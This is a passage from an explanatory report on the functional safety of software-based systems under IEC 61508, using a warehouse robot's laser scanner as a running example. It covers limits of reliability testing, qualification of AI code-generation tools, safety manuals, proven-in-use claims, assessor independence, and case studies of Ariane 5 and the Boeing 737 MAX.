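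They also considered whether developers could do better by fixing each bug and predicting future reliability from the improvement so far. In one experimental program, removing six bugs had cut the chance of failure per input from 0.98 to 0.0008. If that trend continued, the developer would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process each one quickly. If a system has to act once a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, a little over a year of testing is enough to meet even their strict target. This makes testing far more useful for an emergency shutdown system than for a scanner that makes many sweeps a second.

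The robot's developer could count encounters with people instead of hours. At fifty encounters a day, 10⁻⁷ failures per hour is about one failure in 21 million encounters. The developer would have to stage about 62 million encounters. At ten seconds each, that would take 20 years. A simulator could run them faster, but then the claim depends on whether the simulated people and reflections resemble real ones and whether the program that marks the results does so correctly.

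Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that someone who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for 1,000 hours without failure should expect only an even chance of another 1,000 hours without failure. To be much more confident, the observer needs strong grounds for trusting the program before the test begins. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find such faults, but a product with enough of them could still fail often.

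Daniels and Tudor object to the calculation itself, because it assumes that the chance of failure stays constant. A program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run correctly for 35,040 hours and then fail on 29 February 2020. Running a million copies for one hour each wouldn't reveal a fault that appears in the second hour. Defenders of the statistics reply that although software always fails under the same conditions, nobody knows when those conditions will arise, so probability is a fair way to describe the uncertainty.

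Both sides have a point, but the dispute does little to help a developer who wants to prove a very low failure rate by testing. If Daniels and Tudor are right, even 342,000 years of failure-free running might not be enough.

### How good the evidence for the practices is

Direct testing can't support the strictest targets, so a claim to meet them needs independent evidence that the recommended practices work. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject after nearly twenty years and found little hard evidence of this. They called it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still could not agree on what a firm was entitled to claim after following the practices for a given SIL. Nobody was collecting figures on how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

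Such figures would have to cover many projects. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that had succeeded in all *n* past projects. Someone with no other information should estimate the chance of success on the next project as (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that leaves a 1 in 12 chance that the next product misses its target. The calculation also assumes that the next project resembles the earlier ones and that somebody checked whether those products met their targets.

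They also objected in 2011 that reviews, proofs and coding rules aim to leave no faults at all, so they are evidence of how likely the software is to be perfect, but not of how often it will fail if it isn't. A developer might reasonably be 90% confident that the scanner's software has no dangerous fault, yet have no idea whether a remaining fault would cause a failure once a century or once a week.

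Defenders of the standards point to the field record. Daniels and Tudor note that 27,012 commercial jets were in service in 2021, after nearly thirty years of DO-178B and its successor. No passenger aircraft had been destroyed in an accident attributed to software that failed to implement its requirements correctly. This is good evidence that aviation's methods prevent many coding errors, but it can't confirm a rate of 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour. If all those jets had carried the same program and flown 3,000 hours a year, confirming that rate would have taken 37 years without a dangerous failure. In fact, they carry many different programs, which their makers revise.

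The record also leaves out accidents in which the software did what its requirements specified. At Warsaw in 1993, an Airbus A320 ran off the runway after its spoilers and thrust reversers deployed late, because the software was designed to wait until it registered weight on both main wheels. Daniels and Tudor put the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in the same category and conclude that the weakness lies in the requirements. There is no comparable record for IEC 61508, whose users make products as varied as refinery valves and robots.

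Another reply is that nobody should depend on one program being nearly perfect. Under British nuclear guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini cited in 1993, nobody could assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in every 10,000 times it was needed. About 30,000 realistic tests would support that figure. Designers who need greater reliability have to add separate protection. The warehouse robot could have a bumper switch that cuts the power on contact without software, and a lower top speed so that a missed stop does less harm.

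A second program gives less protection than a second mechanism. Daniels and Tudor describe a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had participants write programs independently to the same specification. Each program was very reliable, but several failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The software researcher Les Hatton later calculated from the same data that a majority vote among three versions would fail five to nine times less often than one version, a much smaller improvement than independent failures would give. IEC allows an integrator to combine two sufficiently independent elements of systematic capability 2 and claim capability 3 for the combination. To show that two programs are sufficiently independent, the integrator needs more evidence than that different people wrote them.

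The remaining defence is that no better alternative exists. Littlewood and Strigini accept that asking for stricter practices as the danger rises is a reasonable way to get good software. They want firms to state their confidence openly, design products so that evidence is easier to collect, and publish what they learn. They also suggest accepting a less strict target at first and being open that this is a decision about risk.

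Daniels and Tudor put more faith in formal methods, which use mathematics to check software against a precise specification. They report a 2018 trial by Warwick University's manufacturing group with 48 errors planted in automotive designs. Human reviewers and two software tools all found the errors, but the formal tool, which Tudor's company makes, was 60 to 80% faster and found a 49th that nobody had planted. A proof still covers only the written description of the software and its surroundings, so even a perfect proof of the scanner's code wouldn't help a worker who isn't in the specification.

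The standard's inference is therefore a reasonable rule for deciding when a developer has done enough work to sell a scanner, but it is poor evidence that the scanner's software will have a dangerous failure less than once in 11,000 years. An integrator who treats it as a measurement of the failure rate may leave out the bumper switch.

Experience in service can strengthen the claim later. IEC lets a developer use existing software based on its record, if the developer can show how many copies are running, under what conditions and with what faults. The 61508 Association rejects bulk licence sales as proof of use, because nobody knows whether the customers ever ran the copies. The developer also has to allow for faults that customers never reported. A thousand robots could accumulate enough operating hours to support a claim of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour in less than four years, but only if their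 owners noticed and reported the missed stops.

### Code written by AI tools

Developers also have to account for the tools they use. The second edition of IEC 61508 divides offline support tools, which help with development but cannot directly influence the product while it runs, into three classes:

- **T1** tools produce nothing that can contribute to the running code, such as a text editor.
- **T2** tools test or check the software, so an error in one can hide a defect but not create it.
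- **T3** tools produce output that contributes directly or indirectly to the running code, such as a compiler, which translates what programmers write into machine instructions.

Compilers show why T3 tools need the most care. Many make programs faster by removing instructions that appear to have no effect. An instruction that only matters when the memory is faulty can appear to have no effect, so the compiler may delete the check that would have stopped the robot. The developer should turn this feature off or keep it to a minimum, and treat any change to the setting as a change to the software.

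Tool qualification means showing that a tool is trustworthy enough for its task. For a T3 tool, the developer needs documents that define the tool's behaviour, an analysis of how it could fail, and evidence from past use or tests that it behaves as documented. The developer must justify each new version separately.

By these definitions, a language model that writes the scanner's code is a T3 tool, and one that only looks for mistakes in the code is T2. A model that drafts requirements resembles IEC's example of a T1 tool, which is a requirements tool that generates no code. T1 seems too lenient for such a model, since any requirement it leaves out will also be missing from the code.

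Qualifying a language model as if it were a compiler would be very difficult because no document defines what code the model should write for every request, whereas a compiler has a published language definition. The same request can also produce different code on different days, and a new version of the model may behave differently across all requests.

The developer can instead check the output, which IEC accepts as a way to handle a tool's possible errors. Engineers can read the code a model writes, unlike most compiler output, and that code still has to pass every review and test. After storing the approved code, the developer can rebuild the product without running the model again.

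The checks need to be independent of the model that writes the code. If the model treats "within 80 milliseconds" as an average instead of a maximum, and also writes the tests, stops that take longer than 80 milliseconds can pass those tests. An engineer who writes the tests from the specification has a better chance of catching the mistake.

The third edition will have a new Annex H on confidence in offline tools. In the 2025 draft, IEC made the annex a binding part of the standard. It has sections on planning a tool's use and qualification, classifying the tool in the context of that use, and providing user documentation. Classification by use suits language models because the same model can both write code and review it. IEC's list of changes to Part 3 mentions the tool requirements but not AI-written code.

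In a 2026 draft amendment to the railway software standard, *Railway Applications*, the committee plans to state that the technique table with an entry for AI and machine learning is mainly for designing safety functions and does not strictly apply to support tools. The committee also plans guidance on AI in tools.

Researchers have mostly tried to apply conventional checks to the model's output. Slotosch (2025), in *An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems*, proposes using AI for the architecture, code, tests and reviews of car software. The proposal also calls for classifying every AI tool and checking its output with methods such as static analysis and code coverage. Kirchner and Knoll (2025), in *Generating Automotive Code*, built a pipeline in which language models write C++ and revise it after automatic checks, tests and simulation. They used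 it to produce an adaptive cruise control system and report that the system met its safety requirements. This result is encouraging, but a single system can't show how often the pipeline would miss a dangerous error.

*Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (2025) used an automatic checker to test whether C++ from several models followed MISRA C++, a set of coding rules for critical systems. Such a check covers only part of what matters, because code can follow all the rules and still measure a distance incorrectly.

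In *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) went further and used formal verification to guide a model as it revised its code. "Vibe coding" means accepting a model's code with minimal review, and they conclude that on its own it offers no path to certification under IEC 61508, DO-178C or ISO 26262. For Java code, their method produced verification evidence relevant to those standards, which they describe as a step towards certification, though somebody still has to make sure that the specification is right.

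The chip maker Analog Devices asks in *desirable properties of software* whether developers can still produce the evidence that IEC 61508 requires if AI generates their software. They can if their engineers understand the code well enough to review it and the firm allows time for the review, which may take a team a week for code that a model wrote in an hour.

The developer remains responsible for the software because IEC assigns the duties to the organisation that develops it, whatever tools that organisation uses. Its managers choose the tools and justify the choice, and its engineers approve the code. If a model writes a comparison that ignores objects exactly on the edge of the zone, and the reviewer misses the error, the developer has released a scanner that doesn't meet its specification, just as if a new employee had made the mistake. The developer may have a claim against the model's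 supplier under their contract, but the integrator relied on the developer's claim of systematic capability when it bought the scanner.

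## Handing a component over to the integrator

The scanner's developer knows how the scanner can fail, because its engineers designed the circuits and wrote the software. They don't know how fast the robot will travel, how good its brakes are, how dusty the warehouse is or who will clean the scanner's window. The integrator knows these things, or can ask the operator, but has never seen the scanner's code. According to The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022), this is normal and makes the integrator dependent on whatever information the manufacturer provides.

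The scanner's developer can describe a failure and estimate how often it will happen, but only someone who knows the building can tell whether it is dangerous. For example, if the output signal sticks in the "off" state, the robot stops and won't restart. That is a nuisance in an aisle, but a robot stuck in the doorway of a fire exit could trap people.

### What goes into the safety manual

IEC requires a safety manual for every component that a firm claims complies with IEC 61508. Annex D of Part 2 covers the manual's contents for hardware, and Annex D of Part 3 covers them for software. IEC (2025) keeps the software annex binding in its draft of the third edition. The manual's information can be spread over several documents, but it must be available to anyone who may want to use the component in a safety function.

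The manual first identifies the product and its hardware and software versions, and defines its safety functions and their limits, such as the scanner's 80-millisecond response to objects at least 70 mm wide. It should also name any features that integrators must not use for safety, such as a display or the distance readings the scanner sends to the navigation computer.

A configuration setting can change what the developer's claims mean. Suppose the scanner makes one sweep every 40 milliseconds and switches off after detecting an object in two consecutive sweeps. In a dusty building, a technician might raise the setting to six sweeps to prevent false stops. The response time would rise from 80 to 240 milliseconds, and a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second would travel another 24 cm before it began to brake. The manual therefore has to give the response time for each setting. Some products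 can be configured in ways that achieve no SIL, and the manual should rule those out.

Constraints are the conditions under which the claims hold, such as temperature, vibration, electrical interference, service life, the interval between tests, and security. If the developer hasn't considered security, The 61508 Association expects the manual to state this.

For hardware, the section on failure behaviour lists each way the outputs can fail, the estimated rate, and whether the scanner's self-tests detect the failure. Engineers can predict such rates only to within a factor of about ten, so The 61508 Association considers it misleading to quote them to two or three decimal places. The robot's integrator allowed the scanner 4 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, but if the true rate were three times that, the scanner alone would exceed the 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ allowed for the whole stopping function.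 Software has no failure rates to list, so its developer instead describes how it handles faults and what state it goes to when it can't continue.

The developer must also define the competence that integrators need, which for a scanner would include knowing how to calculate a zone. The developer must list known faults and unfinished requirements too. If the scanner responds slowly during the first second after start-up, an integrator who knows this can keep the robot still for that second.

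Finally, the developer needs evidence for every claim in the manual. The integrator can produce missing evidence itself, for example by testing, but it can't use software in a safety-related system without supporting evidence.

### Four assumptions about the scanner

An assumption of use is a condition that the developer takes for granted and somebody else must make true. The scanner's manual might include these four:

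| Assumption of use | Who must make it true |
|---|---|
| The scanner sweeps horizontally, no more than 200 mm above the floor, and no part of the robot blocks it. | Integrator |
| The zone is at least as long as the robot's stopping distance at top speed with its heaviest load, plus 100 mm for measuring error. | Integrator, using the operator's information about loads and floors |
| Nobody leans or reaches into the robot's path above the sweep. | Operator |
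| Staff clean the window when the warning light comes on, and check before each shift that a 70 mm test rod stops the robot. | Operator |

The second assumption requires a calculation that the developer can't do. Suppose the scanner, controller and drive together take 0.2 seconds to react, and the brakes slow the robot by 1 metre per second every second. The distance is the speed times the reaction time, plus the square of the speed divided by twice the braking rate:

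- at 1.5 m/s, 0.30 + 1.13 + 0.10 for measuring error = about 1.5 m;
- at 2 m/s, 0.40 + 2.00 + 0.10 = 2.5 m;
- at 1.5 m/s on a wet floor that halves the braking, 0.30 + 2.25 + 0.10 = about 2.7 m.

A wet floor matters more here than a one-third increase in speed, and the integrator may have to ask to find out that the floor is wet.

The developer usually has no contract with the warehouse company, so the warehouse staff learn of the last two assumptions only if the integrator repeats them in the robot's manual. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England, a safety switch was useless in 2005 partly because staff didn't know it needed a padlock. Repeating the assumptions isn't enough if pickers have to reach down from the upper racks, because the operator then can't make the third assumption true. In that case, the integrator needs to add another sensor or slow the robot down.

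Some manuals don't say which firm must do a task. The OPC Foundation publishes a communication standard for industrial equipment. Its *Safety manual* requirements make "either the end user or the OEM, or both" responsible for checking cables and network addresses. The OEM is the firm that builds the machine. Each firm can easily assume the other has done the check, so the contract should name one of them.

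A developer can also list only the assumptions it knows about. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, describe a developer that had deliberately avoided any dependence on GPS signals and assured assessors that its software had none. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

### What the integrator has to prove

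After receiving the scanner, the integrator checks that its version and settings match the manual. It also checks that the scanner's systematic capability, a grade of confidence that it is free of systematic faults, is high enough. The integrator adds the scanner's failure rate to those of the other parts. It needs evidence for each assumption, such as a measured stopping distance or the operator's written agreement to do the daily test. It then tests the assembled robot at full speed with its heaviest load, and disconnects wires to check that the robot stops when a signal is lost.

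A SIL applies to the whole safety function because the function also depends on this work. Even if a scanner with systematic capability 3 had no faults, the robot could still run someone over because the zone was too short, the controller's program did not act on the output signal, or the brakes were worn. An integrator that writes only "SIL 3 scanner" in its safety file has not shown that the robot will stop before hitting someone.

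### How car makers and suppliers divide the work

In the car industry, the firms often settle these questions before the component exists. When a car maker and a supplier share safety-related development, ISO 26262 requires them to make a development interface agreement. Each firm appoints a safety manager, and the two firms agree on which activities each will carry out, which documents they will exchange, who is responsible for each task, and what failure targets apply to the supplier's part. The supplier must report problems that could keep it from meeting the agreement.

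Faults at the boundary between the two firms need particular care. Suppose a braking controller occasionally sends the wheel speed 50 milliseconds late. The supplier might consider this normal, while the car maker's engineers assume the figure is always current. Each firm could analyse its own half of the system correctly and still miss the hazard. The agreement should make someone responsible for analysing the signal that crosses the boundary.

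A chip maker that sells the same processor to many car makers has no single customer to make such an agreement with at the start. ISO 26262 allows it to develop a "safety element out of context", a part designed for an assumed use instead of a particular vehicle. The chip maker writes down the safety requirements it expects a car maker to have, along with its assumptions about the rest of the car. It might assume, for example, that a separate circuit will reset the processor if it stops responding. It then designs the processor to meet those requirements and gives customers the assumptions with the product.

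The car maker has to compare the assumptions with the real car. If the car has no reset circuit, its engineers can add one, ask for a different processor, or show by analysis that the car is safe without one. Until they do one of these things, the processor's grade applies only to a car with a reset circuit.

The catalogue scanner is in the same position, although IEC 61508 does not use the car industry's term. An interface agreement leaves less to guesswork, but few scanner makers could afford to negotiate one with every robot builder. Supplying a manual instead costs less, but relies heavily on the integrator to read it and act on it.

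### What a certificate transfers

Many integrators look for a certificate first. IEC 61508 doesn't require one, and anyone can issue one, as The 61508 Association points out. A national body checks the competence and impartiality of each accredited certifier, which gives some protection, but those checks are occasional and cover only samples of the certifier's work.

A good certificate gives the integrator an outside judgement that a particular version of the scanner meets the relevant parts of the standard, up to a stated systematic capability. This is valuable because the certifier may have seen designs that the developer would not show a customer. The certifier's detailed report is usually confidential too, so the integrator has to rely on the certifier's conclusions.

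The certificate covers only the component, not the robot. Its figures may describe the best case, with one particular arrangement of parts, and it may not cover the software version the developer now sells. The integrator also needs to check the certificate's scope. The association advises certifiers to refuse a certificate if a manufacturer asks them to leave the software part of the standard out of the assessment of a software-controlled sensor. If one is issued anyway, an integrator who reads only its headline might not notice the omission.

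A certificate also does not replace the safety manual. The association reads the standard to mean that a component without a manual does not comply, even if it is certified. A component can comply without a certificate if it has a proper manual, evidence and independent assessment. The integrator still has to confirm all four of the scanner's assumptions, whichever testing firm issued the certificate.

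### Relying on a service record

The 61508 Association describes three routes for an integrator that wants to use existing software. The integrator can show that the developer followed IEC 61508. If the developer did not, the integrator can show that the software is "proven in use" or assess the development process that the developer actually used. It can also combine routes, for example by relying on the service record of an old release and assessing the changes made since.

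A service record is attractive when a warehouse company has used the same scanners for years without trouble, but The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) describes the conditions as very demanding. They include:

- a formal system for recording failures that separates safe ones from dangerous ones;
- records of how many hours the devices have run;
- evidence that the old and new applications are clearly comparable;
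- records of every revision of the device's built-in software;
- evidence of how the manufacturer controls quality and changes.

Usually no single firm has all of this information. The warehouse company has the failure records, the developer has the revision history, and the integrator knows what the new robot will do. In process plants, the operator can hand the assessment to a supplier or integrator but keeps overall responsibility for it.

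A proven-in-use argument also requires many hours of operation. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, give the minimum for SIL 1 as 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure, and SIL 2 needs ten times as many. They apply the SIL 1 figure to the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. On their rough assumptions, the machines had completed about 50,000 treatments without an accident before the first overdose. Even if each treatment counted as an hour, that would be only a sixth of the requirement.

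One of the Therac-25's faults appeared only when an operator entered an unusual sequence of keystrokes within eight seconds. Operators needed practice to type that fast, so early experience with slower typists was poor evidence of how the same software would behave later.

Specialists disagree about how closely the new use must match the old one. Schäbe and Braband accept similar environments and conditions that hold approximately. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the software must receive inputs with an identical distribution and that no failure may go undetected. In their example, a rare combination of inputs switches the software into a maintenance mode. If that combination never occurred in earlier service, the software could have an excellent record and still fail regularly in a new application where it does occur. They are right about the mathematics, but hardly any reuse could pass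 their test. The practical course is to treat the service record as supporting evidence and investigate each known difference separately.

Changes to the product cause a similar problem. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) interprets the standards as requiring the compiled software and processor chip to stay exactly the same throughout a record of a year or more. According to Schäbe and Braband, even a bug fix usually makes the software a different component. A developer that repairs faults promptly may therefore never accumulate enough hours on one version. The 61508 Association allows firms to combine the hours from consecutive releases if they can justify this quantitatively.

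IEC is revising its rules on the subject. Its 2016 specification on reuse covers proven-in-use claims only for SIL 1 and SIL 2. The third edition incorporates that specification into the main software requirements and extends it to systematic capability 3 and 4. IEC has also rewritten the Part 7 annex on proven in use. Ladkin and Littlewood consider the annex's current version "sparse and sometimes misleading".

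### Ariane 5 flight 501

The uncrewed European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. About 37 seconds into the flight sequence, it veered off course, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the cause to a component that had worked well on Ariane 4.

Ariane 5 had two identical inertial reference systems, one active and one spare, to measure its orientation and movement. Their software was practically the same as on Ariane 4, including a function that aligned the unit before launch. This function was useless after lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On Ariane 4, this allowed engineers to restart an interrupted countdown without waiting at least 45 minutes for a new alignment, which they had done once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need the function, but the project kept it, presumably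 because nobody wanted to change software that worked.

The alignment function calculated a value called horizontal bias, which depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The software converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number into a 16-bit signed integer, which can't hold a number above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the value became too large to convert. The spare unit shut down, and the active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the force of the air tore the rocket apart.

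Engineers had looked for this kind of error years earlier, identified seven variables that could cause it, and protected four. They left the other three unprotected because the unit's computer was supposed to use no more than 80% of its capacity, and because they believed those three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of horizontal bias, one of the three, on Ariane 4. Project partners at several contractual levels made the decision together. The investigators found no justification for it in the source code, and the volume of other documents hid the assumption from outside reviewers.

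The shutdown was also deliberate. The supplier had followed the unit's specification, which required the processor to stop after any such error, on the assumption that the hardware had failed and the spare could take over. This works for a random hardware failure, but both units contained the same software mistake.

The supplier could have revealed the problem by feeding the unit simulated acceleration signals for an Ariane 5 flight while a turntable reproduced the rocket's rotation. Nobody ran this test, because the partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements. Simulations of the whole flight control system could also have revealed the problem if they had included the real units, as originally planned. In 1992 the project decided to use software models instead, partly because it considered the units fully qualified. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board accepted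 the technical reasons for this decision as valid but saw a definite risk in relying on earlier qualification or previous use on Ariane 4.

The Ariane 4 service record would also not have met the standard for proven in use. Schäbe and Braband count 116 Ariane 4 launches up to 2003, including those after the accident. If each lasted an hour, they would provide 116 of the 300,000 hours needed for SIL 1, and all of those hours would be on a different trajectory from Ariane 5's.

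The specification for the unit didn't mention the limits that its software imposed on the rocket's flight. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board concluded that declaring such limits should be mandatory for every mission-critical device and would have exposed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory. In a safety manual, the constraints would include a requirement that the rocket stay below a stated horizontal velocity while the alignment function runs. The supplier would have had to express the limit as a velocity, since an engineer planning the trajectory has no reason to know what a horizontal bias of 32,767 means.

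Someone would still have had to compare that limit with the planned flight. The partners had jointly decided to leave the variable unprotected and to omit the trajectory data, and the investigators identified no single firm that had to check one decision against the other. The investigators recommended including trajectory data in specifications and tests, checking the software's hidden assumptions against the restrictions on each device, and giving the partners "clear cut authority and responsibility".

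## Assessing, operating and changing the system

Before the robot moves among people, someone who did not build it should judge whether the firms involved have done enough. The warehouse company then does most of the remaining work. It has to control every change to the robot and keep it as safe as it was on its first day, often for many years.

### What the assessor decides

The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019) explains that firms often confuse assessment with validation and auditing. In validation, the integrator tests the robot against its safety requirements. In an audit, somebody checks whether the engineers followed their procedures and whether those procedures work. The assessor uses the results of both, but only the assessment is meant to question whether the requirements were right. If the specification omits a picker who kneels at the lowest rack, a robot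 that doesn't stop for her could pass validation, and the paperwork could pass an audit.

IEC (1997), the draft of the first edition, gives assessors access to everyone who worked on the system and to all relevant information and equipment. They must consider every phase of the lifecycle and can do so in stages, but they must carry out an assessment before the hazards are present. For the robot, that means before it drives down an aisle with people in it.

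Many firms treat functional safety assessment as a single audit at the end, according to Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026). By then, a mistake in the risk target has affected everything built after it. IEC 61511, the process-industry standard, sets five stages for assessment: after the safety requirements, after design, before start-up, after a period of operation, and after a modification. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* describes the assessment before start-up as the minimum.

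The assessor finishes by recommending acceptance, acceptance with conditions, or rejection. For example, the assessor might accept the robot on condition that it runs at half speed until the integrator has measured its stopping distance on a wet floor.

Some robots may never have such an assessment. The 61508 Association notes that two simpler machinery standards, IEC 62061 and ISO 13849, do not explicitly require one, although managers still need some equivalent review. A warehouse company that wants an independent assessment should therefore ask for one in the contract.

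### How independent the assessor must be

IEC recognises three degrees of independence. An independent person took no part in the work under assessment and has no direct responsibility for it, but may be a colleague of the people who did it. An independent department is separate from the departments that did the work. An independent organisation has separate management and other resources. The table gives IEC's minimum degree of independence for assessing the design of the safety-related system and its software, based on the most demanding safety function.

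| Assessor | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent person | Enough | Enough for a familiar design | Not enough | Not enough |
| Independent department | Enough | Enough | Enough for a familiar design | Not enough |
| Independent organisation | Enough | Enough | Enough | Enough |

"Familiar" covers several factors. A firm is likely to need the more independent assessor if it has no experience of similar designs, if the design is complex or uses new technology, or if few of its features are standard. The 61508 Association also considers how much the requirements have changed. A colleague could assess the SIL 2 stop on a robot much like the integrator's earlier models. If the integrator replaced the laser scanner with a learned camera detector, it would probably need an independent department to do the assessment.

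Yokogawa calls the stricter choice preferable at SIL 2 and SIL 3. Under the IEC's firmer rule, the lower level is insufficient once the stricter choice applies. A firm can still use an insufficient level at any SIL, but it must record its reasons.

For the other phases, such as hazard analysis and installation, IEC's draft bases the required level of independence on the possible harm. A hazard that could kill one person requires the same independence as SIL 2, and one that could kill very many people requires an independent organisation.

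A company's size also affects how easily it can find independent assessors. A large manufacturer may have an internal safety group separate enough to count as an independent organisation, while a firm of ten people may have to hire an outsider for even one independent assessor. Intertek finds that many firms discover problems with independence late in a project, when the assessors already work within the delivery team. Intertek sells independent assessments, but its advice to settle who will be independent at the planning stage is sensible whoever does the work.

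The role tables from The 61508 Association could create this kind of conflict. They make the integrator's consultant, who allocated the requirements and wrote the specification, responsible for carrying out or arranging the assessment. A consultant who carried it out would be judging their own work. The tables mention only that higher SILs might need an independent review, whereas IEC requires some independence even at SIL 1.

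IEC says the third edition will have a new Annex B with independence requirements for "functional safety assurance activities". That term is wider than assessment and could also include verification and validation.

A favourable assessment does not relieve the developer or the integrator of any responsibility. The assessor examines evidence and makes a recommendation, but the integrator still chooses the scanner, sets the zone and supplies the robot. If the zone is too short and the assessor misses the error, the integrator has failed to set the zone correctly and the assessor may have failed to check it competently. Under the role tables, the integrator and operator must resolve any shortfalls that the assessor finds. The assessor depends on what the other parties disclose.

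### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Aviation has its own rules instead of IEC 61508, but the duties were similar. Boeing designed the aircraft and integrated its systems, airlines operated it, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the design.

Both crashes involved a software function called MCAS. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which affected how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. If a sensor measured a steep angle between the wing and the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. Boeing first designed it for rare high-speed manoeuvres. That version also required a high acceleration reading, and it could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016, Boeing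 extended MCAS to lower speeds, dropped the acceleration condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

The aircraft had two of these angle sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. On the Lion Air aircraft that crashed in Indonesia, a replacement sensor read about 21 degrees too high, so MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. Comparing the two sensors would have revealed the fault. As integrator, Boeing had a duty to keep one faulty part from endangering the aircraft, and it failed partly because it had underrated the hazard.

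Boeing classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The FAA's guidance allows a major failure up to once in 100,000 flight hours, 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one. In its 2019 final report, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found that this rating had exempted Boeing from the detailed failure analyses that a higher one would have required. The unmet duty was the hazard assessment, which comes before any choice of sensors.

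The rating depended on pilots recognising the problem and correcting it within about four seconds. Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator, but the US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the tests had simulated only the stabiliser's movement, not a faulty sensor, so the pilots didn't face the stall warning or the conflicting speed and altitude alerts that such a fault would also set off. According to a 2020 report by the US House of Representatives' transportation committee, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator session and had considered the result catastrophic. Boeing was responsible for justifying its assumption about pilots' reactions, but some of its own evidence contradicted it.

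Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the FAA's agreement. This was a failure to inform the operator, like leaving an assumption of use out of a safety manual. The airlines didn't know about the function, so they could not train pilots to handle it.

The FAA delegates much of its checking to employees of the manufacturer, who act on its behalf. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 87 certification plans for the MAX to Boeing. The US transportation department's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff had known about the 2016 change to MCAS, but that key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed had not. Boeing failed to send the FAA any certification documents describing this important change, and the FAA failed to pass on what some of its staff knew to the people who needed it.

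A committee appointed by the US transportation secretary concluded in 2020 that the delegation system was effective, and a regulator could hardly employ enough specialists to check everything itself. But formally separating assessors from the design team does little good if the assessors fear the consequences of raising a problem. In a 2016 survey that the House committee obtained, 39% of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA and answered the survey reported undue pressure.

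Some duties also went unmet after the aircraft entered service. In 2017, Boeing learned that an alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors did not work on most MAX aircraft, but it didn't tell the airlines or the FAA until after the first crash. A developer that lists known faults in a safety manual has to keep the list current.

The day before the Indonesian crash, another crew had the same trouble on the same aircraft and regained control by switching off the electric stabiliser trim. According to the Indonesian investigators, the captain's log entry mentioned the speed and altitude warnings, but not the continuous stall warning or the crew's use of the trim switches. The mechanics worked on the faults he had listed, and the aircraft flew again the next morning. The investigators also couldn't establish that mechanics had properly done the installation test on the replacement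 sensor. The airline and the people working for it had a duty to carry out the testing and reporting.

After that crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if MCAS wasn't fixed. It let the aircraft keep flying with a warning to pilots while Boeing worked on new software. This decision again relied on pilots reacting as Boeing had expected, although the crash had given strong reason to doubt that they would. A second aircraft crashed about three months after the estimate.

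### What the operator takes on

When the integrator hands over the robot, it gives the warehouse company that will operate it evidence that the safety work is complete and instructions for keeping the robot safe. Under The 61508 Association's role tables, the operator must confirm that these documents are adequate and build them into its own procedures. From then on, the operator is both responsible and accountable for testing, maintenance and assessing changes. The other firms mainly have to keep their records so they can answer questions from the operator or a regulator.

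The American mobile-robot standard, R15.08, covers this division in three volumes.

| Part | Current edition | Party | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2020, reaffirmed 2026 | Manufacturer | Design the robot for a specified operating environment and document that environment |
| 2 | 2023 | Integrator | Integrate, configure and customise one robot or a fleet for a site |
| 3 | 2026 | User, meaning the operator | Keep the risk acceptable while robots, people and the building change |

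According to The Robot Report, the manufacturer and integrator both have to give the user the information needed to run the robots, and the user has to turn it into training and safe working practices. ANSI describes Part 1 as mainly for industrial sites where the people who interact with the robots have been trained. A warehouse therefore has to train temporary workers and visiting lorry drivers before they enter the aisles, or keep them out.

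### Proof tests

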